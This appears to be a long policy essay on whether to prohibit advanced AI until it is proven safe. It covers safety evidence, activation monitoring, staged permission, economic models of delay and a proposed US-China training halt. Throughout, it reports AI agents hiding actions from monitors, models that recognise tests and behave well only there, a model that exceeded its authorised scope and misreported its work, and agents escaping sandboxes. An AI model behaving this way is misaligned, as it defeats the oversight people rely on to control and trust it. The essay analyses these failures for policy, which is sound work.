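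Failures can also go unnoticed. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in 2026 by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If agents can switch the monitor off when they misbehave, a record with no failures is almost no evidence that the system is safe.

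Ordinary trials don't represent attacks well because attackers look for inputs that make the system fail. If a fraction *p* of prompts cause a failure, even an attacker who tried prompts at random would have a 95% chance of success after about 3/*p* attempts, so three million clean tests can't rule out a successful attack within three million tries. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal and share what works. Once a jailbreak is public, it can work almost every time for people who copy it, until the developer blocks it. Skilled testers can imitate attackers, but Kasirzadeh counts the limits of such testing among the main weaknesses of company frameworks. Testers may also fail to find a way in because they didn't try hard enough.

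Laboratory tests can also miss ordinary problems. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, point out that benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, may not cover the failures that users meet in practice. One of their remedies is a shadowing study. In a hospital, for example, evaluators could see a model's answers on real cases while doctors made every decision without it. This gives realistic evidence at little risk to patients, but it reveals much less about attackers because they would not take part in the study.

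#### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during tests. Models are increasingly able to tell, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. In October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left the company, raised a similar worry about alignment tests, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He described a model that aims for a good score in testing and then behaves completely differently in use. His warning deserves to be taken seriously because of his old job, but the scenario doesn't show how often this happens.

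A large sample of tests can be much less informative if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Three million clean trials then contain only 600,000 that could have revealed a fault, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 200,000. If the model misbehaves only when it is sure that a situation is real, and no test is ever that convincing, extra trials add no information.

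Developers can make tests more realistic, or they can look inside the model. Wasil and colleagues propose a way to test whether looking inside works. Researchers would prepare perhaps 100 models that give identical answers, secretly training some of them to follow instructions only when their inputs suggest that somebody is watching. The developer would have to identify the deceptive models from their internal activity alone. Passing would be impressive, but deliberately trained deception may look different from deception that a model develops by itself.

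In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings about models' internals that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. Developers now routinely inspect those internals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers at OpenAI check a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The whole monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. It gives OpenAI a better chance of catching misbehaviour, but the company would still need to know how much the classifiers miss.

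### Can a developer show safety without building the system?

Critics of prohibition argue that it is circular, because nobody can show that a system is safe until somebody builds it, which the ban forbids. If they are right, a ban "until safety is shown" is permanent.

The objection doesn't apply to a law that forbids only sale. A drug company may make a new medicine and test it on a limited number of patients before approval, and under Tegmark's comparison with medicines, AI developers could do something similar. The objection is stronger against the Statement on Superintelligence, which would prohibit development, and strongest against the Sanders-Casar ban on merely possessing a system with dangerous traits. Supporters of these broader bans have some good reasons to include development, since an AI system, unlike a medicine, could escape during testing and attack another company.

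#### Evidence from smaller systems

Researchers can often learn about a large system from a smaller one. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and the models' behaviour. Researchers can also imitate the problem of supervising something smarter than its supervisor. Wasil and colleagues describe an OpenAI experiment in which a model the size of GPT-2 supervised the training of the far more capable GPT-4, much as people might one day have to supervise a superintelligence. Humans could still check GPT-4's answers, but they might have no way to check a superintelligence's.

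Good behaviour does not always carry over from one model to the next. In a Wall Street Journal interview that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorised scope and was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done. If alignment can get worse between successive versions, evidence from a much smaller model is a weak basis for trusting a much larger one.

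#### Permission in stages

A regulator could instead let developers advance one step at a time and require new evidence before each step. OpenAI's 30 November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, applies this idea to successive capability thresholds. Staged permission breaks the circle because developers build each system, but go only a little beyond what they already understand. Short steps keep the earlier evidence relevant but require many reviews, while long steps bring back the original problem.

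OpenAI prefers to base its thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second drawback is serious because a model could become far more dangerous without crossing a threshold. It was a gain from step-by-step reasoning, in OpenAI's o1, that persuaded Dean Ball to support regulation. OpenAI's published scores also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

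Another limit of staged permission is that each stage must itself be safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were at the testing stage. A developer therefore has to show that it can contain the next model before it gathers evidence that the model is safe to use.

#### Formal proof

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every possible input, including ones that no tester would think of, and researchers could prove some properties of a design before training anything. Wasil and colleagues report progress on the narrow problem of proving that slight changes to an input will not change a model's output, but they found few formal guarantees for frontier systems. A proof that a model never helps anyone make a weapon would first need a mathematical definition of "helps", which is hard to write because the same fact about chemistry may help a student and a poisoner equally.

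Proofs about ordinary software are more realistic. A developer might prove that a sandbox's code blocks all internet access, which would support a safety case for training. But the proof would apply only to the setup it describes. The escape at OpenAI in September began with a configuration error, and correct code does not protect against being configured wrongly. Some researchers hope to replace today's methods with new kinds of AI that come with guarantees from the start. Wasil and colleagues think such systems may take more time or resources to build, so a government might have to require them above some level of capability.

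Together, these replies answer the claim that prohibition until safety is shown must be permanent. They make a good case for a law that permits contained research and proceeds in short steps. They don't yet offer a way to show that a superintelligence would be safe, because evidence from small models may be misleading, proofs cover too little, and a long series of stages could end at a system that nobody can check.

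### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. At this stage developers can test partly trained versions of the model instead of having to predict everything in advance. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

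The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set levels at which that recognition blocks further progress. They should use partly trained models to attack the sandboxes and find weaknesses, and store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. The automated graders that reward a model should not see its written reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its plans.

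IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The executives in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

These rules address the summer's failures more directly than a limit on release would. Giving individuals a veto is better than relying on a committee that can outvote its most worried member. But everyone with a veto works for the company, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. Mowshowitz thought full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current practice, though he was not sure it would be enough.

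OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. Before training resumed, teams of its agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. To judge how much difference this makes, an outsider would still need to see a safety case and be able to challenge its assumptions.

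### Acting before the evidence is complete

The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe applies to standards of proof as well as to bans, because capabilities change faster than researchers can study them. In the year before their report, agents went from reliably completing coding tasks that take a programmer under 10 minutes to completing ones that take about half an hour. Developers would have long since replaced such a system by the time researchers finished a careful two-year study of it.

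Requiring developers to prove safety gives the public more protection while the evidence is incomplete, but a government can still pass a bad rule that is hard to change. If a government had written particular refusal tests into law a few years ago, developers might now be passing them with models that recognise the tests. A law could make this less likely by fixing the claim that a developer must prove and the maximum permitted risk, and letting a technical body update the kinds of evidence that count.

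### What would a scientific consensus look like?

The Statement on Superintelligence asks for "broad scientific consensus", but a poll showing that most scientists think a system is safe can mislead when the possible harm is extreme. Suppose 90 out of 100 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and the other 10 put it at 1 in 100. If a government weights every expert equally, the average is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the majority's estimate. Even if 99 experts chose the lower figure, the average would be about 1 in 9,000. A regulator who wants to know whether the majority is right has to examine why the others disagree.

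Scientists could much more plausibly reach a consensus that the safety case for a particular system holds than that superintelligence in general is safe, because safety depends on the design, the safeguards and the people in charge. Independent teams would need enough access to repeat the main tests, which is difficult when one company owns the only copy of the model. Critics could say in advance which results would change their minds, and the developer could run those experiments before anyone voted.

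The *International AI Safety Report* is a partial precedent. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. But the panel gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy, and the report summarises research without making specific recommendations. A similar body could set out where scientists agree and differ. To lift a ban, it would also have to decide whether the remaining disagreement was small enough to accept, which is partly a judgement about how much risk people should bear.

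## What does waiting cost, and what does going ahead cost?

How much risk people should accept depends partly on what they lose by refusing it. Delaying a more capable model by a year may also delay a medicine that it would have helped to find, but going ahead could lead to a catastrophe that kills everyone. Several economists and a philosopher have tried to compare these losses on a common scale. The best policy in their models ranges from launching superintelligence at once to never launching it, depending on the assumptions.

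### A small model of delay

Suppose each year of delay costs society a benefit *B*, a catastrophe would cost *L*, and delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from *p₀* to *p₁*. The delay saves an expected (*p₀* − *p₁*)*L*, so it pays for itself for up to

*T* = (*p₀* − *p₁*)*L*/*B* years.

If *B* is 1, then *L* is the number of years of benefits that a catastrophe would destroy. If waiting cuts the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, society should be willing to wait up to 10 years when *L* is 1,000, but no more than one year when *L* is 100.

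*T* is the longest delay worth having, which may be much longer than the best one. For example, suppose the probability starts at 2% and halves every year, and *L* is 1,000. Each year of waiting loses 1 unit. The first year saves 10, the second 5, the third 2.5, the fourth 1.25 and the fifth about 0.6. The best delay is therefore four years, although even 19 years would be slightly better than none.

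A lack of safety progress can reverse the case for delay. If *p₁* equals *p₀*, then *T* is zero and every year of waiting is a loss.

The other is a less careful builder who takes the lead. Suppose a careful developer can reduce the risk to 1% by waiting, but a rival whose system carries a 5% risk may finish first. If the probability of that is *q*, the average risk after the delay is

(1 − *q*) × 1% + *q* × 5%.

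When *q* is 25%, this reaches 2%, the same as the risk without a delay. If the rival is more likely than that to win, the delay makes a catastrophe more likely. The result therefore depends on both how likely rivals are to continue and how careless they are.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for getting richer. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to a rate *g* of 10% a year but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone in each year of use. Society should keep using it as long as

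*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, counted in years of average consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. If *δ* is 1%, AI is worth its risk until *v* reaches 10. If *δ* is 2%, the limit is 5, which Americans have already passed, so they should not use the AI at all.

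How long it takes *v* to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they already are. People should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed limit, however rich people become. They should then stop using the AI after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. Jones describes his 1% and 2% risks as "completely made up", so these results illustrate how the trade-off works but don't measure its actual size.

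In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at launch. Society should go ahead if the risk is below

*δ*\* = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁,

where *U*₀ is total expected wellbeing without AI and *U*₁ is total expected wellbeing if the launch succeeds. With *γ* at 2, the limit is 4.9% for an AI that raises growth to 10%. Making everyone infinitely rich at once raises it only to 7.1%. If the faster-growing economy's AI also halves death rates, however, the limit jumps to 29%. Longer lives do not lose their value the way extra consumption does, and they offset the chance of dying in a catastrophe directly. On this model, the argument for going ahead quickly depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

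### Why Bostrom would often launch early

Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, makes medicine the centre of his argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 more years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if AI-designed treatments keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching extends the average life as long as the probability *x* of killing everyone satisfies

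(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

That allows any risk below 97%. If successful AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk. Let *p₀* be the risk at the start, *m₀* the annual death rate before launch (1/40), *m₁* the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The best time to launch is

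*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)],

or immediately, if the formula gives zero or less. Put another way, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that point comes at about 19%. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a world that starts with a 20% risk should wait about eight months, and one that starts at 50% should wait a little over nine years. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, the world that starts at 50% should launch at once, because waiting would cost more years of life than it saved.

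The small model makes these results look less strange. About one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting, so killing everyone is roughly as bad as 40 years of delay. With *L*/*B* at 40, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about five months. Someone who also cares about future generations would use a much larger *L* and could justify a far longer wait. Bostrom recognises this and leaves those generations for another paper.

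The results also depend heavily on how much people value distant years. Bostrom's first timing model treats the thousandth year of a life as worth as much as the next one. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the world with a 50% risk and 1% annual safety progress should wait 29 years instead of launching immediately. Bostrom also thinks it might make sense to postpone the launch for 50 years if people could expect medical progress without superintelligence to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. He doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, which matters because the AI that Tegmark praises, such as AlphaFold, might help produce it.

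In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom reasons that older people have more to gain from an early launch than the young, but Häggström, who is 58, is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom does not recommend a policy, and he warns that his models assume somebody can simply choose the launch date.

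### Why a more powerful technology might need to spread more slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster, and some sectors that had adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Society doesn't know at first whether a disaster is coming, but it becomes more optimistic as time passes without one. If *μ* is the probability it gives to an eventual disaster, and *λ* is the rate at which disaster arrives if it is coming at all, then

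d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

Starting from 50%, with *λ* at 10% a year, society would still give disaster a 27% probability after ten quiet years.

A sector should adopt the new technology when

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη*[*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) − (*α* − *δ*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

*Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the rates at which they improve. *α* measures how well the new technology suits the sector, *δ* the damage it would do there after a disaster, *η* the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *ρ* how heavily society discounts the future. The left side is what the sector gains by switching now. The right side is the chance that disaster strikes now and the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

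Suppose the new technology produces 1.5 times as much as the old one but would do damage worth twice its own output after a disaster. Let *λ* be 10%, *η* one half, *ρ* 5% and *g*ₒ 1%. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, the sector should wait until society thinks the probability of disaster is below 10%; if it improves by 4% a year, the threshold falls to 6%. Faster improvement justifies more caution because the technology's capacity for damage grows along with its usefulness.

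In this model, better technology makes people less eager to adopt it because they lose little by waiting. The household that represents society never dies, so if no disaster comes, it will still be there to enjoy the technology's enormous later benefits. In Bostrom's model, people who die during the delay miss those benefits for ever, so a ten-year wait matters to someone with cancer. This difference explains much of why Bostrom's paper warns about delay and the other paper recommends it.

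Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Supporters of deployment with safeguards believe that real use reveals faults that testing misses. If they are right, the model still supports starting with a few low-risk sectors, but its case for waiting before anyone starts is much weaker. Either way, companies in the model adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage, even when they judge the danger correctly.

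| Model | What delay costs | What going ahead risks | What waiting achieves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, second version | Growth and, in some cases, longer lives | Extinction | Nothing, because the choice is now or never | With *γ* at 2, accept up to 4.9% for growth alone, or 29% if death rates also halve |
| Bostrom, timing model | The lives of people who die before launch | The death of everyone alive | The risk falls at an assumed rate | Usually wait months or a few years at most, unless the risk is very high |
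| Acemoglu and Lensman | Output from the new technology | Damage that some sectors cannot escape | Society learns how dangerous the technology is | Adopt gradually, starting where the damage would be smallest |

### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Jones leaves out safety research, though he notes that it might be best to delay using AI until the risk is lower. Houlden extended the model to allow a pause in *The AI Dilemma*. A correction from August 2025 reports an error in the code and that pausing was the best choice in some cases. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the benefit of further safety work with the danger of other disasters during the wait. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should gamble even more, which fits Bostrom's results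 for people alive today.

All these results depend on how quickly safety research works, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan shows how this uncertainty affects two promises based on proposals from the AI Futures Project. A developer must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1%, and it must finish no more than a year late, since a rival could catch up in about that time.

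In Gan's scenario, development would take 18 months at full speed. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve its danger 5.8 times. Even if the developer put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of a little over 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so if safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no schedule could meet both the deadline and the danger ceiling.

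One workable schedule starts with only safety research and then follows the original development path. Because the developer's computing power quadruples each year, a year's wait lets it follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. If productivity is just high enough for one version of this schedule to work, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 75%, so they can't show that a real delay would reduce risk this much for so small a loss.

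Gan also explains how a pause can increase the danger. Running a powerful model creates some risk every month, and building a stronger one creates a separate risk that depends on how much stronger it is. Slowing down adds months of the first risk without reducing the second. If a law halted training and companies used their spare computing power only to serve customers, they would learn nothing new about safety during those extra months. A halt on building data centres has the same problem unless somebody also pays for safety research.

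The growth of computing power during a pause could help or hurt. In Gan's account, the developer uses the extra computing power to do more safety work while building at the original pace. Bostrom worries about an "overhang", in which chips and algorithms improve during the pause and AI then leaps ahead when it ends. The outcome depends on what developers are allowed to do afterwards, so a law that controlled only the length of the pause could produce the overhang. The law would also need to limit how fast developers could go when they restarted.

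Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system is built, when researchers can examine the system itself, and recommends going "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This supports a waiting period between training and wider use, like the one Amodei proposes, more than a ban on training. But this depends on the system staying contained while people study it, and OpenAI's agents escaped in July during that kind of work.

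Some critics would reject the inputs to all these models. An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two longtime critics of environmentalists' predictions of disaster, calls many AI catastrophe scenarios speculative at best. It argues that the high-profile incidents all involved models in training or in tests designed to push them to their limits. These objections are a good reason to distrust a precise value for *p₀* but a weaker reason to rush, because the benefits of superintelligence are speculative too, and an incident in a test can still harm people outside it, as one did at Hugging Face.

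### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more basic objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that a strong precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity, gives no guidance because it forbids every option. Applied to superintelligence, the principle forbids building it, because it might kill people. It also forbids banning it, because a ban might kill people by delaying medicines, and the ban's supporters can't prove otherwise. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Here, they may notice only the danger of a rogue AI, or only the danger of delay if they have a dying relative.

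Sunstein's argument works well against people who think "better safe than sorry" settles the matter, but less well against those who say one danger is larger than the other. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he accepts a narrower principle, that regulators may take special measures to prevent an activity's worst outcome if it would be catastrophic, even if they can't estimate its probability. He still wants them to consider what those measures cost and whether they create catastrophic risks of their own.

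The philosopher Stephen Gardiner sets stricter conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He borrows a rule from John Rawls, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner thinks this rule is reasonable when people lack reliable probabilities, when some of their options have unacceptable outcomes, and when they care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum they can guarantee. The first two conditions fit superintelligence fairly well. The third fits a healthy, prosperous 30-year-old much better than someone with a fatal illness, for whom the guaranteed minimum is an early death. Jones and Bostrom reach a similar conclusion by calculating that poor people have more reason to gamble than comfortable people, and Bostrom adds that old and sick people do too.

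People also disagree about what makes extinction bad. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view would lead to lower limits on risk. If 10% of the population died, the survivors could still raise children, rebuild and learn from what happened. Sunstein's catastrophic principle makes most sense to people who value that future highly.

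### The value of keeping options open

The hidden drawback of a choice people can't undo is that they can't act on what they learn later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of developing wild land. If a government builds a dam that floods a valley and later learns that the valley was valuable, it can't get the valley back. The government should therefore sometimes wait, even when the dam's expected benefits exceed its expected costs.

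Suppose a superintelligent system has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A safe one is worth 100 if people build it now and 95 if they wait a year. A dangerous one causes a loss of 1,000 in either case. If they wait, researchers use the year to run a test that never rejects a safe system.

| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 45 |
| Wait, and the test catches no dangerous systems | 40.25 |
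| Wait, and the test catches half of them | 65.25 |
| Wait, and the test catches all of them | 90.25 |

Building is worthwhile on a simple cost-benefit comparison, because 45 is more than zero, but waiting is much better if the safety test catches even half of the dangerous systems. If the test catches none, waiting is a waste. The value of keeping options open therefore depends on how good the test is, and a model that can detect when people are testing it could destroy most of that value.

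Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a policy of this kind. A regulator first chooses between immediate release and an experiment in a sandbox, then uses the results of the experiment to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. In their model this produces the best possible result for society, though in practice the sandbox also has to contain the system. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, prefers in many cases to act after harm occurs, especially by making companies liable for it. Liability keeps more options open at the start. It can work well for harms that a company could pay for, but no court could order compensation after a permanent loss of human control.

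Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, think that anyone who believes transformative AI is possible should want to keep options open, and call the case for radical efforts to do so "overwhelmingly strong". That advice can count against a ban as well as for one. Publishing a model's weights closes off options because nobody can recall every copy, but a delay also closes some off because people who die in the meantime cannot benefit. Bostrom adds that a temporary ban may become permanent. A review date would help with that problem, but people would still die during the delay.

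### Thalidomide and the missing medicines

Drug regulation provides some of the best evidence about the harm from both waiting too long and going ahead too soon. In the late 1950s, doctors in West Germany and many other countries began giving pregnant women thalidomide, a sedative. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected, and each of her requests restarted the 60 days.

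In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug, and to show that it was effective as well as safe. Thalidomide is better evidence for the safety review, which already existed, than for the new effectiveness test. It was an effective sedative, so it might well have passed that test.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 drug law. New drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. Peltzman used data from before 1962 to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and subtracted the money patients saved by not buying ineffective ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on all American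 spending on drugs.

Peltzman's method can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time. Thalidomide itself may have made companies and doctors more cautious, and researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same law. Drug research became less productive in both countries, but the decline was steeper in the United States. This suggests that the law caused part of the decline and that Peltzman overestimated its effect.

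Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) later measured both errors in years of life. From 1992 the FDA collected fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers, which sped up its decisions. The researchers estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe took about 56,000 years of life, which they treated as an upper limit on the harm. In this case faster decisions saved more years of life than were lost, although the FDA still required approval and had mainly become quicker at giving it.

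The comparison with AI fails in one important way, because a country that waited while others built superintelligence might learn that it was dangerous but could not count on escaping the harm. With thalidomide, the United States could wait and learn from countries that had gone ahead, and the harm stayed with the families of the women who took it. Peltzman could also estimate the value of missing drugs from what people paid for similar ones, but no such prices exist for superintelligence. The lesson about faster reviews applies more easily to current AI models, since a regulator with more expert staff could shorten the delay without lowering the standard.

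### Germany's closed reactors

After the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 nuclear reactors within months. It closed the last three in April 2023. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how the country would have produced its electricity without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The extra air pollution killed an estimated 1,100 people a year, and the estimated total cost was about $12 billion a year. The published version, from 2022, lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

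The researchers inferred these deaths from pollution levels, so doctors couldn't say which patients would otherwise have lived. The savings from avoiding accidents and nuclear waste were far smaller, even on generous estimates. Engineers had decades of experience with reactors around the world to support that conclusion, including the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A few safe years would not have been enough, because serious accidents are rare. No such record exists for superintelligence, and a disaster involving it might not leave most of the world able to learn from it, as even the worst reactor accident would.

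Germany shut down working nuclear plants, whereas most proposals to pause AI would leave existing models in use. A pause on training is more like refusing permission for a new reactor. The Sanders-Casar ban on possessing systems with dangerous traits is closer to what Germany did, because it could take away models that people already rely on.

The German study also suggests how to estimate *B*, the benefit lost in each year of delay. The harm came from what replaced nuclear power, and far fewer people would have died if wind farms had replaced all of it. For AI, the replacement would usually be an older model, a specialised program or a human expert, so *B* is only the benefit a new model would add beyond what these already provide.

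## Could a prohibition be enforced while others keep building?

Delay can make a catastrophe more likely if a careless rival uses the time to take the lead. People often shorten this objection to "China will build it anyway", but the full argument is that if any company or country stops, a less careful one will take the lead and build the same technology. This is true only if the rivals are close behind, keep building when the leader stops, and are less safe than the leader would have been.

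### Testing the rivalry argument

Chinese developers are probably close enough to catch up if the United States paused alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would do so in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next country would probably need a couple of years. These figures are for matching the best existing models, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is.

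The estimates rest on rankings from 2025, but the gap has not obviously widened to years since then. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the top score of 58 on its Intelligence Index. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The 12-point gap doesn't convert neatly into months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks that America is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Anyone can also download MiMo's weights, and people who have them would keep them if one country paused. A lead of about six months is long enough for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, but too short for a halt that lasts years.

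Whether China would keep building is harder to judge, because no American government has offered to stop. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when the two governments met in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a technology. Yet in November 2024 both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. China also has reason to doubt that America would reciprocate, since President Trump has promised only to encourage superintelligence.

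The argument depends on rivals being much less safe, and there is little public evidence that they would be. The best-documented escapes of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American companies. They may just publish more about their failures, so this doesn't show that Chinese developers are safer.

The rivalry argument also assumes that a careful developer could keep superintelligence under control. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to do that yet. If they are right, it hardly matters who builds it first, and the argument gives no reason to keep building. If care does reduce the danger, rivalry is a good reason for one country not to halt alone for long. It isn't a reason to reject a halt that includes the country's rivals, provided each country can check that the others have stopped.

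### The most detailed plan for a joint halt

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, have drafted an agreement article by article. America and China would run it through an Executive Council, which other powers could join later, and a technical body would do the daily work.

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use. Anyone may carry out a run of up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, after checking that its code uses only methods from an approved list. Training above 10²⁴ is illegal, although the technical body can make exceptions for things like medical AI and self-driving cars. This ceiling is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's law and the Sanders-Casar bill, and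 training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the ceiling allows. People may keep using existing models, but may train them further with no more than 10²³ operations.

Inspectors can't enforce these limits without knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and put it in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even a broken chip would count until inspectors had certified its destruction.

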